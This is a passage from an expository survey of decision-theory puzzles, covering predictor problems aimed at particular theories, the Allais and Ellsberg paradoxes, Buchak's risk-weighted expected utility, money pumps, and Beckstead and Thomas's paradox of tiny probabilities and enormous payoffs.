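That suggests giving up the test itself. Perhaps X can make the right choice in Skalse's problem even though its followers earn less than others. Declining a lottery ticket, for example, may be right even if the ticket would have won.

The comparison is weak because someone who declines a lottery ticket doesn't know that it would win, whereas the agent's information in Skalse's problem logically implies what is in the opaque box. A better argument for recommending the clear box is that followers of X then get $1,000, whereas they would get nothing if X recommended the opaque one. That is the most X can get for its followers, since the extra $1,000 is available only to people who don't follow X.

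Skalse points out a difficulty with this argument. A follower of Y who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 has surely not made a mistake. If a follower of X would be wrong to do the same, then what is rational depends on which theory one already follows. Skalse suspects that this makes sense only if the two followers face different problems.

The argument makes sense as advice to someone choosing a theory for a whole group, as in Sjölander's comparison of populations. It is less persuasive to an individual facing the boxes who knows that the opaque one is full. She can take $2,000 by departing from X once, and nobody will have predicted it or will punish her for it. If she follows X anyway, she gives up $1,000 to stay consistent with a theory meant to help her get what she wants.

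### Boxes that depend on the agent's credences

*Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a second problem in which followers of TDT can do no better than choose at random. There are ten numbered boxes, and the agent may take only one. After simulating followers of TDT many times, the predictor put $1 million in the box they were least likely to take. If several boxes tied, he chose the one with the lowest number.

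If followers of TDT favour some boxes over others, the money will be in one that they rarely choose. Their best policy is to give each box a probability of 10%. All ten boxes then tie, so the money is in box 1 and they have a 10% chance of finding it. Anyone else can work this out and take box 1. With enough boxes, the predictor can make the chance for followers of TDT as small as it likes.

In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) proves a theorem with a similar set of boxes. He separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions. The belief-forming part gives each option a probability above zero of being chosen. Otherwise the agent couldn't calculate what to expect if she chooses it, as EDT requires. A choice is bad by her own estimate if she expects a smaller reward given that choice than given another.

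An agent must choose one of n boxes. A predictor knows her credences about what she will choose, and he puts the prize in the lowest-numbered box to which she gives a probability of 1/n or less. There must be such a box, because n probabilities all greater than 1/n would add up to more than 1. She knows how he works, so she knows where the prize is and that any other choice is bad. But she gives the box with the prize a probability of at most 1/n, so she must give a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to choosing badly.

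Suppose there are three boxes, and her credences that she will take boxes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The prize is in box 2, the first box with a credence of 1/3 or less. She knows this, yet she is 70% confident that she will take another box. With 100 boxes, she would be at least 99% confident that she would miss the prize.

The theorem concerns only what she expects, so she could still take box 2 and find the prize, although she didn't expect to. But she can't become confident that she will take the right box while the predictor still knows her credences. If her credence in box 2 rises to 0.8 before he fills the boxes, he puts the prize somewhere else.

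Hoang concludes that a decision procedure may often choose the option with the highest conditional expected reward, but that none can be sure of doing so in every problem. He compares this to "no free lunch" theorems in learning theory, which suggest that no single property identifies the good learning algorithms. He would rather look for properties that only certain families of decision procedures can satisfy.

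One can avoid the theorem by restricting the decision problems allowed. Hoang's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that always chooses the act with the highest expected reward. There, the reward for an act can't depend on how likely AIXI thought it was to perform the act. Hoang finds this unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world, because others can study it and respond to what they learn. One could also deny, as Spohn and Levi do, that a deliberating agent has credences about her own choice, in which case the predictor would have nothing to base the prize on.

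### Wanting to choose irrationally

In the cases so far, someone arranges the payoffs. Schwarz (2019), in *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, gets a similar result from an agent's own desires. She likes apples, but she has a stronger and independent desire not to maximize expected utility. She must choose between an apple and a banana. Suppose that getting the apple adds 1 to the value of an option and failing to maximize expected utility adds 2:

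| Which option maximizes expected utility | Value of the apple | Value of the banana |
|---|---|---|
| Only the apple | 1 | 2 |
| Only the banana | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

If only the apple maximizes expected utility, the banana is worth more, so the apple doesn't maximize expected utility. The other two rows lead to contradictions in the same way. Schwarz concludes that at least one of the options has no well-defined expected utility.

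He thinks the desire needn't be stronger than her other desires. With these two fruits, it does need to be. If failing to maximize were worth only 0.5, the apple would be worth 1 and the banana 0.5, so the apple would be best without contradiction. But the contradiction returns if she is choosing between two apples, one only slightly better than the other.

Schwarz assumes that a decision theory shouldn't put strong constraints on what people ultimately want. One could avoid his conclusion by ruling out desires about expected utility, but that would be a real restriction. As he points out, a person may value being practically rational, and it is hard to see why a theory should allow that desire but not its opposite.

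Gaifman's *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999) had already described an agent with a financial reason to choose irrationally. Adam may take one or both of two boxes, each containing $10. Someone he trusts completely offers him a $100 bonus if he chooses irrationally. Taking only one box would normally be irrational, since he could have $20. But if he takes one box to get the bonus, his choice is rational, so he won't get it. The same argument applies if he takes both boxes to get the bonus. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because if that is rational, it doesn't earn the bonus either, and he would do better to take the $20.

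Gaifman compares this to the liar paradox, in which a sentence states its own falsehood. One might say that the sentence is neither true nor false, and similarly that Adam's choice can be neither rational nor irrational with respect to the bonus. He should then ignore the bonus and take $20. But that makes taking $20 the only rational choice, so taking $10 would be irrational and would earn him $100. To stop the argument from starting again, Gaifman holds that the offer has no place in Adam's deliberation, though it still has a meaning for everyone else. If Adam takes one box on a whim, he will be surprised to receive the bonus.

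### Whether we can forbid the self-reference

All these cases are circular, because the agent needs to know the payoffs to evaluate her options, but the payoffs depend on how she evaluates those options or on how likely she thinks she is to choose them. The cases differ in who can avoid this difficulty. Followers of other theories can profit from Skalse's boxes and from the problems aimed at TDT. In Hoang's problem, the prize depends on the credences of whoever is choosing, so adopting another theory doesn't help. To avoid the difficulty in Schwarz's case, the agent would have to change what she wants.

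Circularity of this kind doesn't always make a problem badly defined. In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the agent sees the result of the prediction and could apparently choose to falsify it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) avoids this by making the prediction depend on her decision rule instead of her decision, so what she does on seeing the boxes can't alter the prediction. Skalse's boxes meet this condition, because their contents depend on X and not on what anyone takes. The remaining circularity is inside X, whose verdict depends on the contents of the box and also determines them.

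Gaifman would forbid that circle too. His acyclicity principle allows an agent's reasons for choosing an option to refer to the options, but not to her choosing one of them. The exception is a choice meant as a signal to someone else, as when a person goes to the airport to meet a friend because she wants the friend to know that she chose to come. Gaifman argues for the principle directly, not only as a way to block paradoxes. He thinks one can try to bring something about but can't try to have an intention merely in order to have it.

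He applies it to a less artificial case. Eve is deciding whether to lend Clive money. Refusing has a utility of 0, and by her own estimates lending has an expected utility of 8.9. Cassandra, who is good at predicting people, thinks Clive is unlikely to repay. By her estimates, lending has an expected utility of −3.3. She also predicts that Eve will lend the money. Eve gives Cassandra's estimates a weight of 0.8 and her own a weight of 0.2, which makes lending worth −0.86, so she should refuse. But refusing would prove Cassandra's prediction about Eve wrong. If Eve therefore lowers Cassandra's weight to 0.7, lending is worth 0.36 and she should lend. Lending would prove the prediction right and raise Cassandra's weight again, which favours refusing.

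Gaifman argues that Eve can't use Cassandra's advice to make a choice and also use that choice to judge how reliable the advice is, so she should ignore the prediction about herself and refuse. This is sensible, but it means Eve has to ignore a prediction that she will count as evidence about Cassandra as soon as she has chosen.

If the principle is applied to Skalse's boxes, a follower of X can't use the fact that X doesn't permit taking the opaque box as a reason to take it. The contradiction doesn't arise without that step. But X must still permit something, and the person who fills the boxes can find out what it is. A follower of Y can use the same information because it is a fact about a theory she doesn't follow. She will do at least as well as the follower of X, and $1,000 better if X permits only one box.

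## The Allais gambles: independence against a preference for certainty

In 1953, Maurice Allais published an example in which an agent makes two choices between gambles, knowing the chances of every prize. Unlike most of the conflicts so far, it involves neither a predictor nor payoffs that depend on what the agent or her theory would choose.

In the first choice, she can have:

- Gamble 1: $1 million for certain.
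- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

In the second, she can have:

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) explain in *Risk writ large* that people would rather not risk a certain million, but when they will probably get nothing anyway, they accept an extra 1% risk for a chance at the larger prize. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a version with smaller prizes in 1979. According to *Anomalies in expected utility theory*, 82% of their participants preferred a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing.

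### Why no utilities fit both choices

Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the agent's utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If she maximizes expected utility and prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

If she also prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

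and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

This contradicts the earlier result. The argument works for any utilities, so it holds even if the first million matters more to her than the next four.

The subtractions rely on independence, because they assume that removing an 89% chance shared by both gambles in a pair can't affect which is better. We can make the same argument without utilities. Compare a sure million with a risky prize, a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Gamble 1 is an 11% chance of the sure million plus an 89% chance of $1 million, and Gamble 2 replaces the sure million with the risky prize. Gambles 3 and 4 are the same as Gambles 1 and 2, except that the 89% chance is of nothing instead of $1 million. If the sure million is at least as good as the risky prize, independence implies that Gamble 3 is at least as good as Gamble 4. If the risky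 prize is at least as good, independence implies that Gamble 2 is at least as good as Gamble 1. So anyone who can compare the two prizes and strictly prefers Gambles 1 and 4 violates independence.

One way out is to redescribe the outcomes. Getting nothing from Gamble 2 may be worse than getting nothing from Gamble 4, because she gave up a guaranteed $1 million. How much worse it has to be depends on her other utilities. Suppose getting nothing normally has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 2. Gamble 2 then has a lower expected utility than Gamble 1 only if the regretful outcome has a utility below −9, so the regret must lower her utility by more than nine times what $1 million adds. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.2, anything below −1 is enough. Regret could therefore explain some people's choices, but not those of someone who feels no such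 regret and still prefers certainty.

### Savage's lottery tickets

Allais and Leonard Savage argued about independence at a colloquium in Paris in 1952, an encounter that *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) revisits. Savage had a personal reason to take the example seriously. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954, he admits that he initially chose Gambles 1 and 4 himself, in a version with half the prize money. He changed his mind after picturing the gambles as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets:

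| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

The two gambles in each pair have the same outcome if one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, so Savage considered only tickets 1 to 11. On those tickets, Gamble 1 is the same as Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 is the same as Gamble 4. He preferred the sure prize to the risky one, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

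Savage thought he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any higher. The man then realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

The table shows what the sure-thing principle requires, but it isn't a separate argument for the principle. Savage himself says that looking at the gambles this way amounts to using the principle repeatedly. Someone who prefers Gambles 1 and 4 can accept every entry in the table but deny that she should compare the rows one column at a time. She likes Gamble 1 because every ticket wins a million, which is a feature of the whole row. Savage also allows that anyone who keeps such preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, is more sceptical of the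 whole method. He regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy with a gambler in a pure game of chance, and thinks the analogy is sometimes unconvincing.

### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak's theory, discussed earlier as a possible defence of CDT in the Frustrater, allows a rational agent to choose Gambles 1 and 4. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) counts attitudes to risk as a third component of rational choice, alongside utilities and probabilities. She thinks a rational agent can mind risk to utility itself. The standard theory rules this out, though it allows an agent to avoid risking money because extra dollars are worth less and less to her.

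To apply the theory, list the utilities of a gamble's possible outcomes from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ. The risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. The function r describes her attitude to risk. As *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out, r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility, and r(p) = √p describes someone who seeks risk. With r(p) = p², she gives less weight to improvements that she isn't certain to get, so she is averse to risk. Theories that describe how people actually choose, such as cumulative prospect theory, already used functions of this kind, according to *What is risk aversion*.

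Using r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, the values are:

| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

The agent therefore prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Moving from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 reduces her chance of winning at least $1 million from 100% to 99%, which lowers the gamble's value by 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199. Moving from Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 reduces that chance from 11% to 10%, which lowers the value by only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021. Both moves also give her a 10% chance of winning $5 million instead of $1 million, which adds 0.01. This gain is smaller than the first loss but larger than the second.

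Thoma and Weisberg think this risk function is rather extreme. An agent who has it and values each dollar equally would refuse a coin toss that either wins her $299 or loses her $100.

Thoma and Weisberg also doubt that Buchak's theory permits the Allais choices. Grouping outcomes can change a gamble's risk-weighted value, so Buchak applies the theory only to final outcomes, which specify everything the agent cares about. But having $1 million isn't a final outcome, since the agent might still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the prize's utility and with a standard deviation of 0.2. Gamble 1 is then worth about 0.887 and Gamble 2 about 0.900, so the agent should take Gamble 2, though she still prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

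Replacing p² with another power of p doesn't seem to restore the pattern, though an exponent between 2.05 and about 2.9 does if the standard deviation is 0.1. But then she must be almost certain that nothing in her life will go badly enough to cancel out the benefit of $1 million. A defender could let her decide how finely to describe her outcomes, since people usually think of the million simply as a gain. The theory's advice would then depend on the description she chose.

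### Paying to avoid free information

Other arguments for independence consider what happens when an agent makes several choices in a row. Savage points out that free information can't make a decision worse for someone who maximizes expected utility, because she can always ignore it. (He sets aside news that is painful to hear, such as that an illness is fatal.) But free information can make a decision worse for an agent who follows Buchak's theory.

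Suppose that before she chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, someone offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, she gets $1 million whichever gamble she chooses. If it is, Gamble 2 gives her a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she prefers it to the sure million. Accepting the information therefore leads to the same prizes as choosing Gamble 2 now, which is worth 0.9901 to her. If she refuses, she can take Gamble 1, which is worth 1, so she would give up as much as 0.0099 units of utility to avoid being told.

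An evidentialist may also pay not to look inside the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, but the Allais gambles involve no predictor whose forecast could explain paying to avoid information. The same difficulty arises with Gambles 3 and 4 for someone who, like Savage, would still prefer the sure million after hearing that the ticket is one of the first eleven. She prefers Gamble 4 at first but would take Gamble 3 if she heard this, so she may pay not to be told.

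Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, shows that an agent with Allais's preferences can lose money even if she knows in advance about every offer she will receive. In his argument, applied to Allais's gambles, a fair coin determines whether she holds Gamble 2 or Gamble 3. After the toss, a trader offers to exchange Gamble 2 for Gamble 1, or Gamble 3 for Gamble 4, for a fee small enough that she will accept. But before the toss, apart from the fee, her prospects are the same with or without the exchanges: a 45% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 5% chance of $5 million.

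Before the toss, the trader offers to leave her alone for a slightly smaller fee. She accepts because she knows she will otherwise pay the larger one. She ends up with her original gamble, minus the smaller fee, although she could have kept the gamble for nothing by refusing every offer.

### Sophisticated and resolute choice

The agent who pays the trader is following sophisticated choice, which means she predicts what she will prefer later and makes the best choice she can now, given that prediction. A defender of Buchak's theory can say that this is rational, because the agent has no way to make her later self refuse the exchange. Gustafsson agrees that her first choice is rational given her preferences, but he objects to the preferences, since they are the reason she can't keep her gamble for free. Anyone who accepts the defender's reply has to give up the principle that a rational agent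 never pays for something she knows she could keep for nothing, and has to accept that free information can be harmful.

The alternative is resolute choice, in which she makes a plan and keeps to it. In the earlier example, she could listen to the information and take Gamble 1 whatever she hears. She would then have her sure million and would have no reason to pay anyone. But if she hears that the ticket is one of the first eleven, she has to turn down a prize worth 1.65 to her for one worth 1. Gustafsson considers several accounts of how she might do this, and rejects them all:

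- She might follow the plan against her own preferences. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational if her preferences already reflect everything she cares about.
- She might change her preferences to fit the plan. But if she has to replace her original preferences to avoid a loss, this suggests that there was something wrong with them.
- Making the plan might leave her unable to do anything else. This would give her an extra option that the original problem didn't include, and the trader could offer her a version in which using that option costs too much.
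- She might care about keeping to her plans, so that a million dollars is worth more to her if she planned to take it. Gustafsson compares this to caring about sunk costs, because her reasons for making the plan no longer apply.

His argument assumes that whether an option is rational depends only on what can still happen, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. The economist Peter Hammond used a similar assumption in an influential argument for independence in 1988. A critic might object that assuming separability comes close to assuming the conclusion. Independence requires the agent to ignore tickets 12 to 100 because they give the same prize whichever option she chooses, and separability requires her to ignore them once she has learned that none of them won.

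Separability is easier to accept, because those tickets can no longer affect what she gets. A resolute agent can reply that she was choosing among whole plans, and that the tickets which didn't win were part of what made Gamble 1 safe. Similar reasoning leads a follower of UDT to pay $100 in counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails. Anyone who finds that payment absurd should hesitate to defend the resolute agent this way. In Gustafsson's example, someone with Allais's preferences can't both choose based only on what is still possible and avoid paying for nothing.

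### Ellsberg's urn

In the Allais gambles, the agent knows the chances. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a similar case in which she doesn't know them all. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and she will draw one at random. According to the lecture *An Objection to Decision Theory?*, most people would rather win £100 if the ball is red than if it is black, but they would also rather win £100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

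If the agent picks the bet she thinks she is more likely to win, her first choice implies that she thinks red is more likely than black, and her second implies the opposite. Adding yellow to both bets reversed her preference, contrary to the sure-thing principle. Buchak's risk function doesn't explain this on its own, because an agent with precise credences would still choose the bet she thinks she is more likely to win.

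Imprecise credences can explain these preferences. Suppose the agent judges each bet by the mixture of balls that makes it look worst. A bet on red then has a 1/3 chance of winning and a bet on black has no chance, while a bet on black or yellow has a 2/3 chance and a bet on red or yellow only 1/3. But Gustafsson argues that his money pump works against these preferences too.

Ellsberg concluded that theorists should avoid applying Savage's principles in some circumstances of this kind. In a 2020 experiment cited in the lecture, Jia, Furlong and colleagues explained to participants how avoiding unknown chances was losing them money. Participants became less averse to unknown chances, but the aversion didn't disappear. They also became more willing to take risks with known chances, although the explanation gave them no reason to.

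## Small chances of enormous payoffs

People who make Allais's choices won't give up a sure prize for a slightly riskier one. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a series of trades in which each small risk seems well worth taking, but taking all of them seems mad.

A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years but works only with probability 0.999. He then offers her a hundred years with probability 0.999², and keeps offering swaps that each multiply the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

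| Swaps made | Years if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 in 10^22 |

No single swap looks like a mistake, but after 50,000 of them she will almost certainly die that night, even though she could have had another year.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

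Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness: for any finite payoff x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite payoff y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for certain.
- Timidity: however strictly we define a small loss of probability, there are a finite payoff x and probabilities p and q, with q only slightly smaller than p, such that getting x with probability p is no worse than getting any finite payoff with probability q.
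- Non-transitivity: some option A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a small enough loss of probability. Starting from a sure payoff, we can therefore build a chain of gambles, each better than the last, that brings the probability as close to zero as we like. If each swap multiplies the probability by 0.999, as the devil's do, reaching one in a trillion takes about 27,600 swaps. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff, so the theory is reckless.

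The definitions apply to one kind of payoff at a time, so a theory may, for example, be timid about years of life and reckless about the number of people saved.

### Putting a limit on utility

If every year is equally valuable, each swap multiplies the woman's expected utility by 9.99, so she should accept them all. Under expected utility theory, she can avoid recklessness only if the utility she can get from extra years has an upper limit.

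Suppose x more years have a utility of x ÷ (x + 100). The first hundred years are then worth 0.5, and no number of years is worth as much as 1. After five swaps, she has a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, which is worth 0.994016. A sixth swap would reduce the probability to 0.994015. The new ticket would be worth less than that however many years it offered, so she stops after five swaps.

Buchak's risk-weighted theory also needs a limit on utility. In this theory, a chance p of payoff y has value r(p) × u(y), which can be as large as we like if u has no limit. If r(p) = p² and every year is equally valuable, each swap still multiplies the ticket's value by 9.98.

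A limit on the value of extra years for one person is easier to accept than a limit on the value of saving more people. On a utilitarian view, helping a million people is a million times as good as helping one of them by the same amount. Beckstead and Thomas are also sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, since additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad.

Their main argument against timidity uses a raffle. A mechanism will save 1,000 people if a ticket wins, which has a 10% chance. Suppose that, on a timid theory, this is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large. A redesigned mechanism saves 10,000 people 99% of the time if the ticket wins, and 999 people the other 1% of the time. This seems much better. In the next version, a winning ticket saves 100,000 people 99% of the time and 998 otherwise. After 1,000 such changes, the mechanism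 has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. On the timid theory, this is no better than the original mechanism, even though each change seemed to improve it.

If each change is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final version is better than the original. The timid theory therefore implies that at least one change is not an improvement, even though each multiplies by ten the number of people the mechanism will probably save, at a small risk of saving one person fewer.

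A limit on total value also makes the importance of what we do depend on events we can't affect. If enough good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world may already be close to the limit, and ending extreme poverty would add almost nothing. One could instead count only the difference the agent makes, but Beckstead and Thomas cite separate objections to that.

A limit does not rule out all long shots either. In one example, the historians of a utopia are almost certain that its past was equally good. The government can give everyone alive a modest benefit if the historians are right, or give a few people a similar benefit if they are wrong and the past was terrible. If they are right, the world is so near the limit that the benefit to everyone hardly counts. The theory may therefore recommend the second option, which helps only a few people, and only in the unlikely case that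 the historians are wrong.

### Ignoring very small chances

In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Nick Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of this idea more recently. If the woman ignores any chance below one in 100,000, for example, she will see no value in the devil's last ticket.

Under the simplest version of the rule, which outcomes she ignores depends on how finely she describes them. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If she counts these as separate outcomes, she will ignore all of them, even when she has a 50% chance of getting the ten years.

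Beckstead and Thomas therefore formulate a better version, which they call tail discounting. The agent ranks a gamble's possible outcomes from worst to best. An outcome is extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. She compares gambles by their expected value given that the outcome isn't extreme, and uses the extreme outcomes only to break ties.

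This theory is still very odd near the threshold. It implies that a chance slightly below the threshold of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a chance slightly above it of creating one. It also still favors long shots just above the threshold. If the threshold is one in 100,000, then for any given sure thing, there is a finite payoff so large that a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of it is better. Making the threshold vague might soften this result, but it wouldn't remove it.

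Small risks can also add up. Suppose someone repeatedly offers the agent a dollar to take a one-in-a-million risk of death. If she ignores the risk each time, she will accept every offer, and after a million offers she will have had a 63% chance of dying. She could instead apply the threshold to her whole policy, but then the theory has to specify how many future decisions to group together.

Smith may not have wanted to prevent recklessness. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) reports that Smith prefers a version in which the threshold for any gamble with finitely many outcomes is below the probability of its least likely outcome. Each of the devil's tickets has two outcomes, so this version gives the woman no reason to refuse them.

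### Accepting recklessness

Wilkinson defends recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, an agent can either donate $2,000 to a charity that will certainly use it to prevent one death from malaria, or fund speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that funding the research will make it possible to create infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory recommends funding it even if that chance is one in 10^100.

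Wilkinson also finds this intuitively wrong, but he thinks our intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. He cites research in which jurors were equally likely to convict whether the fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000. In another study, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

This weakens the intuition against the devil's last ticket. But it may also weaken the intuition that each swap is an improvement, because people who are insensitive to small risks would overlook a loss of 0.1%.

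Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. He says people who reject it must turn down attractive trades like the devil's. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability matter. Their rankings will depend on remote events, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. And they will often fail to rank gambles as they already know they would if they learned more.

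The drawbacks of recklessness are clearer when infinite payoffs are possible. A reckless agent would give up any sure finite payoff for a tiny chance of some much larger finite one. An infinite payoff is better still, so she must prefer any chance of one, however small, to any sure finite payoff.

This may make little difference to what we should do today, because helping our descendants to flourish is good in finite terms and may also be the best way to increase the chance of an infinite payoff. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that it would change our reasons. The main reason not to smoke would be to live long enough for someone to discover how to give us infinite value, and the awfulness of lung cancer would hardly matter.

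Recklessness could also change what people should do in the future. Suppose a civilization has reached the limits of technology and is almost sure that infinite payoffs are impossible. It can build a utopia or keep looking for an infinite payoff. If its members are reckless, they will probably spend nearly all their resources on the search and continue until they are completely certain that it will fail.

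### The St Petersburg game

Recklessness causes trouble even if all payoffs are finite. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gets $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 if it happens on the third, and so on. The expected payoff is

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …,

which is infinite.

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) ask how much a ticket to the St. Petersburg game is worth to Lin, who values every dollar equally however many she has. The ticket is worth more than any finite sum, because for every n, a version that pays nothing if the game lasts more than n tosses is worth n dollars. But it can't be worth an infinite sum, because the game always pays a finite amount. So no sure outcome is exactly as good as the ticket.

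Suppose Lin has ticket A for one such game. A stranger offers her ticket B, for a separate game with another coin, plus $100 in exchange for A. The trip to meet him costs $50. B plus $50 is better than A, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid only $16. She thinks A is worth more than any finite sum, so she would keep it whatever B had paid, and she goes home $50 poorer.

If she could foresee this, she would stay at home. Suppose instead that the stranger will visit her, tell her how much A has paid, and offer her B in exchange for A plus $100. Whatever she hears, she will accept the trade. But before hearing it, she thinks B minus $100 is worse than A minus $50, so she would pay $50 to prevent the visit. Someone with Allais's preferences may also pay to avoid free information, but Lin follows expected value in every gamble with finitely many outcomes.

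Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which extends Savage's principle to infinitely many events. Suppose exactly one event on a finite or infinite list must happen, and each has a positive probability. If the agent finds one option at least as good as another given each event, she should find it at least as good overall. If she also strictly prefers it given one of the events, she should strictly prefer it overall.

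Lin prefers B given any particular result for A, and she prefers A given any particular result for B. The principle therefore requires her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

Russell and Isaacs argue that the best arguments for Savage's principle support this extension equally well. An agent who violates either can pay to avoid information or choose a plan that is sure to do worse than another. This is awkward for anyone who uses such arguments to defend expected utility but wants utility to be unbounded. It isn't a problem for Buchak, who already rejects Savage's principle.

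The extended principle rules out any endless series of options in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. A reckless agent's preferences always generate such a series, because for any payoff there is another so large that she would prefer an even chance of it to the first payoff for certain. But the principle allows infinite value. Someone may think that a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park, so that any increase in the chance of the aquarium matters more than any increase in the chance of the park. If the only possible outcomes are those two trips and staying at home, she satisfies the principle.

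Russell and Isaacs aren't sure whether to accept it. They quote Vann McGee's objection that an agent with bounded utility would have to give up a thousand years of bliss, starting at some distant time, for a Snickers bar today. They also discuss a man who would prefer any chance of a longer life, however small, to a guaranteed $1, provided the extension was long enough. His preferences seem reasonable, but they lead to Lin's problems.

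Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory has a similar problem even if it doesn't use expected utility. They consider two principles:

- If A would turn out at least as well as B whatever happens, A is at least as good as B.
- If A is better than every possible outcome of B, A is better than B.

For any payoff x₀, recklessness implies that there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, a payoff x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble can then give a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, a 1/8 chance of x₃ and so on. By the first principle, this gamble is at least as good as each of these chances alone, so by transitivity it is better than every payoff it could yield. The second principle then implies that it is better than itself. A transitive, reckless theory must therefore violate at least one of the principles.

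Infinite gambles also complicate Wilkinson's case for fanaticism. He criticizes its opponents for failing to rank gambles the way they know they would if they learned more, but Lin has the same fault. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, argues that the general principles behind this objection and behind Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies are inconsistent with fanaticism. Restricted versions do support it, so the dispute is over whether the restrictions are justified. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, replies that the premises of the argument about remote events can still be defended.

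### Giving up transitivity

The woman could also accept every swap but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. Following Temkin, she might compare neighbouring tickets by the number of years they offer, since they are almost equally likely to work, but compare the first and last tickets by their probability of working.

If she prefers the first ticket to the last, the devil can turn the swaps into a money pump by offering to return her original ticket for a small fee. She could refuse to pay if she thought neither ticket was better, but she would still have traded a sure year for almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, but they think the paradox is a fair reason to take that option more seriously.

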